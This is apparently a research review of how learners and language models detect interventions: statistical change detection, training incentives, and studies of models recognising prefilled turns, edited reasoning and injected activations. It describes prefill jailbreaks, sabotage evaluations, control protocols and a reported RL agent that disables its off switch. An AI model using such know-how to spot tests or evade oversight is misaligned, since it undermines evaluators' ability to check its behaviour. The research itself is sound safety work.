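If 251 of a million items are altered, $\beta = 0.6$. Their presence becomes detectable at $r = 0.1$, a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations. Most of them can be identified only at $r = 0.6$, a shift of about 4.1. Separating all of them from the ordinary items takes a shift of about 8.6, because the lowest altered score has to exceed the highest of nearly a million ordinary ones.

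These thresholds are also asymptotic, and here the difference matters even with a million items. The expected counts above a well-chosen cut-off show why:

| Shift | Cut-off | Ordinary items above it | Altered items above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 3.4 | 337 | 11 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 32 | 17 |
| 4.1 | 3.8 | 72 | 155 |

At a shift of 1.7, the 11 extra items are too few to stand out, because the count of the other 337 varies by chance by about 18 either way. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample sizes needed close to the boundary can be enormous. A shift of about 2.5 is a more realistic requirement for a million items.

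The row for 2.5 also shows how a learner may detect that its operators sometimes intervene without being able to tell when. It would find about 49 items above the cut-off when it expected 32. This excess of three standard deviations is fairly strong evidence of intervention if the learner chose the cut-off in advance. But each of those 49 items has only about a one-in-three chance of being altered, and the other 234 altered items are among the remaining 999,951.

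The learner wouldn't know which cut-off to use, since the best one depends on the size of the shift. For weak shifts it is twice the shift, because scores that high, though rare in both groups, are relatively less rare among the altered items. Higher criticism, the method that gives the paper its title, doesn't require choosing a cut-off in advance. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey's story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey's statistic measures how far the number of significant results exceeds what chance would give. Donoho and Jin compute it at every significance level up to a limit and take the maximum. They proved that this test succeeds wherever $r$ is above the boundary, even when the number of altered items and the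 size of the shift are unknown. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) describes simulations in which the test's values clearly separated sets of a million ordinary items from sets of a million that included about 1,000 with a shift of 2.

The model doesn't fit the running example exactly, because a matched replacement leaves the mean of $X_2 - X_1$ at zero and raises its standard deviation from 1 to about 1.7. With 251 matched replacements scattered among a million episodes, the learner should expect differences larger than 4.5 in about seven ordinary episodes and two altered ones. An excess of two could easily be due to chance. But 21 matched replacements in a row would be enough to trigger a CUSUM alarm, even with CUSUM set to allow only one false alarm per million episodes.

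### When the ordinary distribution is unknown

The analysis so far assumes that the learner knows both distributions. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) describes the theory for that case as settled. A real learner would have to estimate at least one of the distributions.

Not knowing the new distribution need not add much to the detection delay. The learner can estimate it from the most recent observations and use the estimate in the log-likelihood ratio. In *Quickest Change Detection with Post-Change Density Estimation*, Liang and Veeravalli (2023) proved that two such tests still achieve Lorden's delay to a first approximation as false alarms become rare, provided that the new distribution is smooth enough to estimate well. Neither test needs examples of altered data beforehand.

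Not knowing the ordinary distribution is more serious, because every false-alarm guarantee depends on it. The learner first needs a stretch of data that it can safely treat as ordinary. *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (2025) proves that when both distributions are unknown, tests can still detect changes quickly with few false alarms, but only if there are enough observations before the change. If an operator intervenes from the start, there are no such observations. *Sequential Change Detection Under Markov Setup With Unknown Prechange And Postchange Distributions* (2025) estimates the ordinary distribution from an initial sample, and finds that errors are more likely than when the distribution is known. For such cases, *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) reverses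 the usual problem by fixing the acceptable delay and then making false alarms as rare as possible.

Detecting scattered interventions is especially sensitive to errors in the reference, because the evidence for them lies in the extreme scores. Suppose that the ordinary scores in the million-item example have a standard deviation of 1.03, but the learner's reference puts it at 1. About 51 ordinary items would then exceed the cut-off of 4. That is slightly more than the 49 items expected to exceed it with a correct reference and 251 altered items. A language model's reference comes from its training data, so a small drift in how users write could look the same as rare interventions.

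One remedy is to estimate the ordinary spread from the data under test, assuming that most items are ordinary. Donoho and Jin did this when looking for genes that differ between patients with two types of leukaemia. They rescaled the scores using the scores' own mean and standard deviation. Assuming that unaffected genes follow a normal distribution, they got a higher criticism p-value of about 0.00005. When they instead built the reference distribution by randomly shuffling the data, the p-value was about 0.01, which is still significant.

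## What training rewards a system for inferring

Training lowers a loss or raises a reward, so it favours inferring when and where operators intervene only where the inference improves the score. Unlike an ideal analyst, a trained network does not have the task of finding interventions unless someone sets it.

### What a regime label is worth

Language models first learn by predicting text, and the usual penalty is the log loss. If a model gave probability $q(y \mid x)$ to the output $y$ that turned out to be correct, the penalty is $-\ln q(y \mid x)$. Let $R$ be the regime. A predictor that sees the input $X$ but not $R$ does best by averaging its regime-specific predictions, each weighted by the probability of that regime given the input:

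$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

A predictor that also had the regime label could use $p(y \mid x, r)$ directly. Its average saving is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(Y \mid X, R)}{p(Y \mid X)}\right] = I(Y; R \mid X)$$

This is the conditional mutual information between the regime and the correct output, which measures how much information $R$ adds about $Y$ once $X$ is known. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) give a reason to use this measure in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*. They require that processing the outcome without losing relevant information never increase the measured benefit of a label. With three or more possible outputs, only mutual information meets this requirement, up to a constant factor.

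If both regimes call for the same output, the saving is zero, however easy the regime is to detect. (The label also adds nothing if the input already settles the regime, but then the network must have learned to read the regime from the input.)

Without a label, a system must rely on clues. If a clue helps predict the output only by indicating the regime, it can help at most as much as the label would. Suppose an operator alters 20% of episodes, and the correct answer to a question is "yes" in 90% of ordinary episodes but 30% of altered ones. Odd formatting appears in 50% of altered episodes and 5% of ordinary ones.

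| What the predictor has | Probability of alteration | Probability it gives to "yes" | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the regime | 20% | 0.78 | 0.527 |
| The formatting clue | 71% if present, 12% if absent | 0.47 or 0.83 | 0.489 |
| The regime label | 100% or 0% | 0.30 or 0.90 | 0.382 |

The clue saves 0.038 nats and the label 0.145. If "yes" were correct in 90% of episodes in both regimes, neither would save anything.

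A reward for correct answers gives a weaker incentive to infer the regime than the log loss does. If "yes" were correct in 60% of altered episodes instead of 30%, the label would still reduce the log loss by 0.045 nats. But a system rewarded only for correct answers should pick "yes" in both regimes, so it would gain nothing from knowing which one it is in.

Language models often get both kinds of training, prediction first and reward afterwards. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines this combination in agents whose familiar action may no longer work. After prediction training, the models hedged, switching actions after each failure about as often as a Bayesian player would. Reinforcement learning (RL) then made their decisions firmer and closer to optimal. But when the researchers made switching rare in the prediction data, RL made it rarer still, because a reward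 can only strengthen an action the system already tries. A reward for responding to interventions would probably have the same limit.

### Which predictions depend on the regime

In the running example, where $X_1$ is a request and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are a model's two replies, $X_3$ equals $X_2$ plus noise in every regime. Information that an operator replaced the first reply therefore does not improve a model's prediction of $X_3$ from the request and that reply.

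A hidden common cause changes this. Suppose again that unrecorded reasoning $U$ shaped both replies, and that the operator sometimes makes the crude replacement. After a request of 2 and a first reply of 0, the second reply follows $N(-2, 1)$ in an ordinary episode and $N(0, 2)$ in an altered one. If the operator alters one episode in ten, an episode with these values has about a 45% chance of being altered. The best prediction gives the ordinary distribution 55% of the weight and the altered one 45%, so its mean is −1.1.

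So training a system to continue a text rewards noticing an edit when the original words would have carried information about something that still affects what comes next. The training data must also contain edits, or something that resembles them, because the incentive is zero if $R$ never varies in that data.

### Networks that learned to reason about causes and changes

In an early demonstration, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network by RL on small random causal graphs (*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Each graph had five variables, one of them hidden, and the network had four steps to gather information. The environment then forced one visible variable to −5. The network picked a variable and received that variable's value as its reward.

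A purely correlational strategy makes wrong predictions here, because it infers from the −5 that the forced variable's causes also have unusual values. On graphs it had never seen, the network earned more reward than the best such strategy, even when it had gathered only observational data. Its advantage appeared only when the forced variable had a parent, which is where causal and correlational predictions differ. Networks that could run their own interventions did better still when a hidden common cause was present.

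In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that a network could learn strategies for experimenting without acting during training. Their agent imitated an expert who set each of five variables in turn and then used the results to maximise one of them. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training records but strongly influenced it in the tests, where the agent discovered the link through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had trained only on text prediction. Given four worked examples, it could extend an experimental strategy to a case they left out, but only if they included explanations or reasoning.

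Both experiments used interventions with known targets. Dasgupta and colleagues' environment indicated to the network which variable had been forced, and Lampinen and colleagues' agent received a record of its own last intervention. These systems learned what follows from a known change, not how to infer an unknown change from the data. However, Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Faria and colleagues in which a network inferred causal relations from data containing unlabelled interventions.

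In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) studied a problem closer to detection. They trained several kinds of network, including transformers, to predict the next toss in sequences of 256 coin tosses in which the coin's bias changed at unmarked points. The only training signal was the log loss on these predictions. The best networks nearly matched an optimal Bayesian algorithm that averages over hypotheses about where the changes occurred.

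The networks also learned the timing of the changes. When changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned to predict them perfectly. Their predictions were no longer optimal when the test pattern differed from the training pattern. A network that learns to detect interventions this way will apply the timing pattern from its training data to new data.

Results differ on how exact this learned inference is. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) found that the uncertainty of small transformers matched the correct Bayesian values to within a fraction of a bit on two artificial tasks. In October 2026, Chen, Du and colleagues reported a less favourable result in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* They studied transformers that adapt to a new slot-machine problem by reading past actions and rewards, with no change to their weights. Earlier theory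 held that, under ideal conditions, such a model samples its actions from a Bayesian posterior.

The researchers tested two properties that any such sampler must have:

- Its action probabilities should not change if someone reorders the past results, or changes individual rewards while keeping each arm's total the same.
- Its current probabilities should equal the average of its later ones, taken over futures that it generates itself. A Bayesian reasoner who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today.

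All three versions of the model failed every test of the first property, except for a redesigned version that was built to ignore order, and even that version failed when rewards changed. The two versions that could generate futures failed tests of the second property in all but two settings. Yet some of these models chose actions about as well as Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian method.

With 5,000 samples per test, even small errors could produce the tiny p-values. The results still show that good decisions are weak evidence of coherent probabilities. A system might respond sensibly to likely interventions even if its implied probability of an intervention changed with irrelevant details, such as the order of the evidence.

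### When a model takes its own output as evidence

A model that acts also produces part of its own input. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show how this can mislead the model. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

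Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. Let $\theta$ be the prize's location and $a$ the box that the model picks at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain of the prize whichever box it picks:

$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1$$

But the choice had no connection to the prize. It was an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, and the correct probability is

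$$P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta = a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ortega and colleagues call the error self-delusion. It arises because $\theta$ is a hidden common cause of the expert's choice and the result, much as $U$ was for the two replies. In a simulated slot-machine problem, a model that treated its past actions as evidence tended to repeat them and settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it found the best arm in all three runs.

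The remedy in *Shaking the foundations* is a different training signal for actions, called counterfactual teaching:

1. The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples an action of its own.
2. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the log loss scores the model's prediction against that.
3. The model's own action stays in the history, and the environment responds to it.

The model sampled its own actions without knowing $\theta$, so they carry no information about $\theta$ beyond what the preceding history already provides. Minimising the log loss therefore teaches the model not to treat them as evidence about $\theta$. Training on observations from the environment is unchanged.

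This method needs an available expert because a recorded demonstration does not show what would have happened if the model had acted differently. Another recording may contain the model's action but come from a case where the prize was elsewhere. Lampinen and colleagues show that recordings can sometimes be enough if they include experiments and the agent can run its own experiments after training.

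The same reasoning applies to inserted text. Training a model to predict human writing rewards it for treating earlier words as evidence about what their author knew. But words the model sampled carry no extra evidence about a user's unstated circumstances, and neither do words substituted by an operator who did not know those circumstances. A model that had learned to discount its own words could handle both correctly without telling them apart, unless its original reply reflected reasoning it could no longer see.

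### What robustness to interventions requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it copes with many interventions. Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Each intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing its value or shifting it. Suppose the agent decides optimally under every such intervention and every random mixture of them. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such decision problems, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the utility.

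The proof uses the points where the best decision changes. For example, suppose an agent bets on whether $Y$ is 0 or 1. An experimenter leaves $Y$ alone with probability $q$ and otherwise forces it to 0. If $Y$ is naturally 1 with probability $p$, then betting on 1 is best when $qp > \tfrac{1}{2}$. If the agent switches its bet at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8. Other interventions determine the rest of the model in a similar way. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible utility, the method recovers an approximate model, with an error roughly proportional to the shortfall.

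The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that an outsider who could see its decisions under every intervention could reconstruct the model from them. The theorem does not show that the network has a separate component that stores this model.

It also doesn't show that the agent can locate an intervention, because the agent receives a description of each one as an input. Later theory often keeps this set-up. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for instance, defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies. Richens and Everitt argue that their result still covers agents that receive no description, because a description can only make the task easier, and the harder task requires everything the easier one does. A robust agent must therefore know the ordinary mechanisms. To locate an intervention, it must also recognise from its inputs which mechanism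 has changed.

If two interventions call for different decisions, an agent that does well without being told which one occurred must respond to them differently, so it must have some evidence that tells them apart. It does not have to distinguish interventions that call for the same decision.

The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the agent decides well under interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned less complete models. Their proofs also assume that the agent's decision does not affect its environment, which rules out most conversations. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites an extension to tasks where decisions do affect the environment. The paper also handles unknown interventions directly, with a planner that keeps a joint probability over the state of the world and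 the regime.

Agents that behave alike in ordinary conditions can differ under intervention, as the two maze agents did. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) constructs two causal models that fit the same observed data but imply opposite decisions once an intervention fixes one variable. An observer who sees only that data cannot tell which model an agent has learned.

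### Objectives that ignore an intervention

An agent may also have clear evidence of an intervention but no incentive to use it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose actions a supervisor sometimes replaces. The learning algorithm receives the action that was carried out, which may differ from the one the agent's policy chose, so its data can contain evidence of the replacement.

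Whether the final policy takes account of the replacements depends on the objective. Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, estimates the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$ from the equation

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The maximum assumes the agent will be free to take the best next action, and the equation omits the supervisor's rule for replacing actions. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody replaced any actions, as long as training keeps covering every action in every state. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward do account for the replacements.

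Two small grid worlds illustrate the difference. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning ignored the interventions in both worlds, which was useful in the first, where it left the off switch alone, but harmful in the second, where it drank the whisky. An evolutionary method that maximised total reward disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Both methods trained in the same environments, so the difference came from their objectives rather than the evidence available.

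The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, and the interventions change actions rather than inputs, so the results do not automatically apply to language models. A language model also learns from many tasks. It may represent the intervention regime because one of those tasks rewarded doing so, even if its current objective does not reward acting on that information.

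## Whether models recognise edits to their own earlier text

A language model receives its earlier replies as part of the conversation, labelled as the assistant's turns. A prefill puts someone else's words under the same label.

Evaluators use prefills because some situations, such as an agent partway through sabotaging a project, are too rare to wait for. If a model can tell that someone else wrote the sabotage, its refusal to continue is weak evidence about what it would do after starting the sabotage itself. Researchers also use prefills to study jailbreaks and to replay one model's transcripts with another. Some control protocols, which are safety procedures for using a model that developers do not trust, edit or replace the model's outputs as it works.

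### Authorship by label

Many models accept inserted text because they judge authorship by the turn's label. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same message in the assistant's, the user's or the system's turn and asked 25 open-weight models who had written it. Seven met the study's criterion for claiming only the messages in the assistant's turn. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for those messages and at most 0.07 for the rest.

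The wording was identical in every position, so these models were relying on the label rather than recognising their own writing. In six of the seven models, the researchers overwrote the part of the activations that carries the label, and the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less. To notice a prefill, a model needs evidence in the text that outweighs the label.

### A benchmark of trivial preferences

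A model that rejects a harmful prefill may be reacting to the harm rather than to the edit. Wang and colleagues therefore used choices with nothing at stake, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They asked each model 1,527 of these questions in seven wordings and kept only those it answered the same way all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had 652 of these stable preferences. Eight models had enough to test.

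The researchers then inserted text into the model's reasoning, into the opening of its answer, or as an entire earlier turn. When they inserted an entire turn, the user then asked for a final answer. Some edits argued against the model's usual choice, while others argued for it as a control, because a model might notice only that an opinion was unusual for it and not that the text had been inserted. In the main trials, the tested model had written the inserted text itself after being told which side to argue for.

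Wang and colleagues measured two things. Detection came from a follow-up question that raised the possibility of tampering and asked whether all the earlier text was the model's own. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. Resistance meant that the model's final position departed from the inserted one, whether or not it mentioned an edit. These are the results for Opus 4.5 when the edit opposed its preference:

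| Edited text | Flagged as foreign | Flagged, but followed | Not flagged, but resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged an unedited reply. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on edited and unedited text, was between 55% and 68%. A model that always answered "me" would score 50%.

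The false-alarm rate matters because real edits could be rare. Zero false alarms in about 650 unedited replies is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.5%. At that rate, if an operator edited one reply in a thousand and the model caught a third of the edits, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it detected 95% of the edits to its reasoning, and its balanced accuracy on invented turns rose from near chance to about 70%. The wording of the question also had a large effect. When the question did not mention tampering, detection fell for every kind of edit. A warning at the start of the conversation increased both detection and resistance, but it made the model more likely to abandon positions that nobody had edited.

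The 95% figure needs some caution because the format may have given the edits away. Outsiders cannot edit Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put the inserted reasoning in the visible answer, with a tag marking it as thinking. In 97% of the cases where the model flagged such an edit and explained why, it cited an odd structure, mostly this tag. But the paper's examples of unedited answers contain the same tag, and the model rarely disowned unedited answers, so it may not have used the cue it cited.

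Other models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the edits to its reasoning, with few false alarms, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost nothing. Each model had its own set of questions, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5 with several newer models. The reports it publishes with each release, called system cards, measure something closer to resistance to edits than recognition of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a score for "full-turn prefill susceptibility", which rates how badly a model behaves after an automated investigator has inserted harmful turns written as if the model had produced them. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. In June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly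 more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6.

A good score on this measure could mean that the model recognises the inserted turns, or only that it declines to continue harmful conduct, whoever began it. Independent researchers will find it hard to tell which, because outside users have generally been unable to prefill part of a turn since Opus 4.6, and two of Wang and colleagues' three edits require this.

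### Style and preference

To find out what the models were responding to, Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the inserted text while keeping its position and arguments. For Opus 4.5, another model's wording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, while an argument against the model's preference multiplied them by only 1.7. The other two Claude models showed the same pattern. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, another model's wording made no difference to the detection rate, while an opposing argument multiplied the odds by 3.7.

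Resistance depended on the model's preference instead. An opposing argument multiplied the odds of resistance by at least 6.5 in all eight models, and by 32 in Opus 4.5, whereas rephrasing had little consistent effect. Opus 4.5 also resisted more when its original preference was more consistent, but it did not detect edits more often. A model that returns to its usual answer may be giving the answer it would have given anyway.

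Detection fell sharply when the writer of the edits saw five of the tested model's own unedited answers and imitated their style. Opus 4.5 flagged 6% of the edits to its reasoning and none of the other edits. Sonnet 4.5's rate for edited reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less. These edits resemble the matched replacement in the running example, because both look typical of the model and are wrong only in that they don't fit its preference.

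Gemma 3 27B, which had seemed unable to detect any edits, flagged 33% of those written in pirate dialect and 96% of those in a cutesy internet style. It had missed earlier edits partly because they were too close to its own style. DeepSeek V3, however, flagged under 8% even of the stylised edits. Wang and colleagues caution that such text may draw a model into role play, so the rates are not directly comparable with the main results.

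Resistance and detection diverged further on serious topics. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Opus 4.5's resistance to edited reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting the edits fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it typically described the inserted text as its own mistake or blamed a leading question. An evaluator who saw only the resistance could easily have concluded that the model knew about the edit.

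### Longer transcripts and accidental clues

Wang and colleagues also tested models on 500 longer, synthetic agent transcripts in which the agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. Each model continued the transcripts from partway through. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the earlier messages were not its own. The researchers had no unedited transcripts for comparison, because a model can rarely be made to produce such transcripts itself. The result therefore can't distinguish a model that recognises text it didn't write from one that denies all bad conduct, including its own.

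For a proper comparison, six models each produced harmless transcripts of coding sessions, other agentic tasks and ordinary chats, and then judged whether they had written a given transcript. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on coding and 74% on chats. With another wording, Opus 4.5 fell to 54% on coding. Such large differences between tasks and wordings suggest that the models do not have a general ability to recognise their own work.

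Some of the clues the models used had little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to label a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. When shown a successful session by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled it as its own and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

Another clue came from the testing software. When Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, reloaded saved GPT-5.2 messages, it could append a hidden tag containing encoded metadata. The model received this tag, but researchers' transcript viewer did not show it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as proof that it had not written the messages. Removing them lowered its attribution rate from 34% to 10% on chat transcripts, but raised it by a smaller amount on coding sessions.

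The hidden tag is a confounder, because it reached the model along with the foreign text and the model could have answered correctly from the tag alone. Anyone who replays transcripts has to compare the raw requests sent to the model, since the visible conversations may look identical with and without the tag.

### Lower uncertainty on a model's own text

These tests all rely on what a model answers or does. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) also measured output entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token, which is 0 nats when the model is certain.

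Five models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model's predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, so the result cannot be explained by one model's prose being more predictable for all of them. Llama-3.1-70B did not show this difference before post-training.

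The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. In OLMo-3, a model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, it first appeared after supervised training on example answers, and only in text under the assistant's label. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text without that label, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. The first two stages can use text the model didn't write, so a model can learn to treat its own text differently without training on its own outputs.

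Entropy could be lower on a model's own text even if the model doesn't recognise the text as its own. Such text consists mostly of words the model considered likely, and a run of expected words could make any reader more confident about the next one. G. and Lindsey found evidence of this process in Llama, whose activations tracked how surprising the latest token was. Pushing those activations toward higher surprise made the next prediction less certain.

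This signal is still relevant to detecting edits, because a token's surprise, $-\ln p(\text{token})$, is the term in CUSUM's log-likelihood ratio that a language model can compute without information about how operators write.

A prefill can also conflict with what a model was planning to say. When asked to think of a food, the post-trained model tended to settle on one topic before its first word, much more consistently than the base model. When G. and Lindsey started its answer with something else, such as haggis, the model's entropy stayed higher for the next few hundred tokens.

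### Swapping the stored question

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly whether its response had been prefilled. They told it in the prompt that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and labelled it "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

To find out what the verdict depended on, the researchers used the internal states that a transformer stores for each token it has read, which later tokens consult. They replaced the stored states of one question with those of another and left the text of the answer alone. The swap changed the verdict in both directions:

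- The model answered "Think of a food" freely and correctly reported no prefill. After the researchers swapped in the states from "Describe haggis", it reported a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight topic areas for at least one timing of the swap.
- The researchers started the answer to "Think of a food" with words about haggis, and the model correctly reported a prefill. After the same swap, it stopped doing so. In the five areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of "prefilled" had been between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

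The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the review. The model therefore seems to compare the stored states with the answer when it has to report. This comparison is separate from the surprise signal. When G. and Lindsey applied only the part of the swap along the directions for surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same. The remaining part reproduced the full effect.

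G. and Lindsey interpret the stored states as the topic the model intended to write about, but those states also encode the question. Anyone who read "Describe haggis" followed by an answer about pizza would suspect that something was wrong, even without access to the model's intentions. The correct reports are harder to explain this way when the request is "Think of a food", because haggis is a reasonable answer, though one that begins "Haggis is" may look abrupt. The experiments show that the verdict depends on comparing the question with the answer, but not how much of that comparison is about intention. They also cover only one model, which is well behind the current frontier.

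The false reports illustrate an ambiguity from the running example, where a mismatch between request and reply does not reveal which of them someone replaced. The researchers had changed the model's record of the request, but the model reported a change to its answer. It was allowed only two verdicts, and neither described the change correctly.

### Which passage was altered?

Most of these tests measure detection. The question usually gives away the location or does not ask for it:

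| Test | What the question reveals | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial preferences | Tampering is possible | Whether any of its text was foreign |
| Replayed transcripts | Usually, that insertion is possible | Whether the earlier messages were its own |
| Llama's verdict | The beginning may be foreign | Whether it was |
| Suspect turn | Which turn may be foreign | How likely that is |
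| Suspect sentences | Which turn may be foreign | Which sentences were |

The last two rows come from a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built by replacing one assistant turn in each of 198 existing conversations with text from another source. All 14 tested models saw the same conversations and had written none of them. The benchmark therefore tested whether models could judge if a turn matched the turns around it, which provides little evidence of self-recognition.

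Claude Opus 4.6 did best at rating how suspicious a turn was. It scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the model rated every replaced turn as more suspicious than every original one. Some older models scored below 0.5. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation about Holocaust denial, the inserted turn was about software, and Claude Sonnet 4 continued as if that turn were not there.

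The models that were best at detecting edits did worst on the sentence task. Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 0.12, while GPT-4o-mini, which was below chance at detection, had 0.55. Wang and colleagues conclude that detection and localisation are different abilities.

A simpler explanation for the low scores is that models may tend to name only the most suspicious sentence. The researchers always replaced the whole turn, so the correct answer was every sentence in it, and a model could get a perfect score by listing every sentence indiscriminately. In one example, Sonnet 4 correctly suspected a replaced turn of 13 sentences but named only the one that seemed oddest. That sentence had been replaced, but the answer's F1 score is only 0.14 because it missed the other 12. A proper test of localisation would replace only some of the sentences in a turn.

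## Whether models can say where their activations were changed

A model can recognise an edited reply by its style, its topic or a stray tag. A change to the model's activations leaves no such clues in the text, because the operator can run the same text with and without the change. If the model's answers differ systematically between the two runs, the difference must come from inside the network. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this design with ten labelled words. The researchers alter the activations at one word or at none, and the model answers with a label or "none".

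The text stays fixed only until the model starts to write. If its activations are still altered while it answers, it may produce odd words and then read them. Some experiments avoid this by scoring only the first word of the answer, and some also stop the change before asking the question.

### Concept injection

Lindsey tested Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. For a word such as "dust", a trial had three steps:

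1. Record the activations at one layer just before the model replies to "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector $v$.
2. Explain to the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer, with strength $\alpha$:

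$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning the concept. The required order excludes cases like one in which Claude Opus 4.1 denied any injection, wrote "amphitheaters" by accident and then changed its answer.

Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. When nothing was injected, none of the production models claimed a detection in 100 trials, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Models usually missed weak injections, while strong injections made them dwell on the concept or write garbled text. Random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 noticed only 9 in 100.

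The explanation in the second step also helped. When Lindsey gave no explanation and asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Operators do not normally tell a model that they are altering its activations, so this result probably better reflects ordinary use.

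### A bias towards "yes"

Adding a vector disturbs the network, which might make it output "yes" more often for any question. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions that Opus 4.1 normally answers with "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

This control can miss a bias toward "yes". A model gives each possible next word a score, or logit, and the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" is the logarithm of the odds between them. Suppose an injection adds 5 to that difference on every question. If the difference starts at −10, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005% to 0.7%, and the model still answers "no". If it starts at −3, the probability rises from 5% to 88%. So if a model is less certain about injected thoughts than about plain facts, a uniform bias toward "yes" will look like detection.

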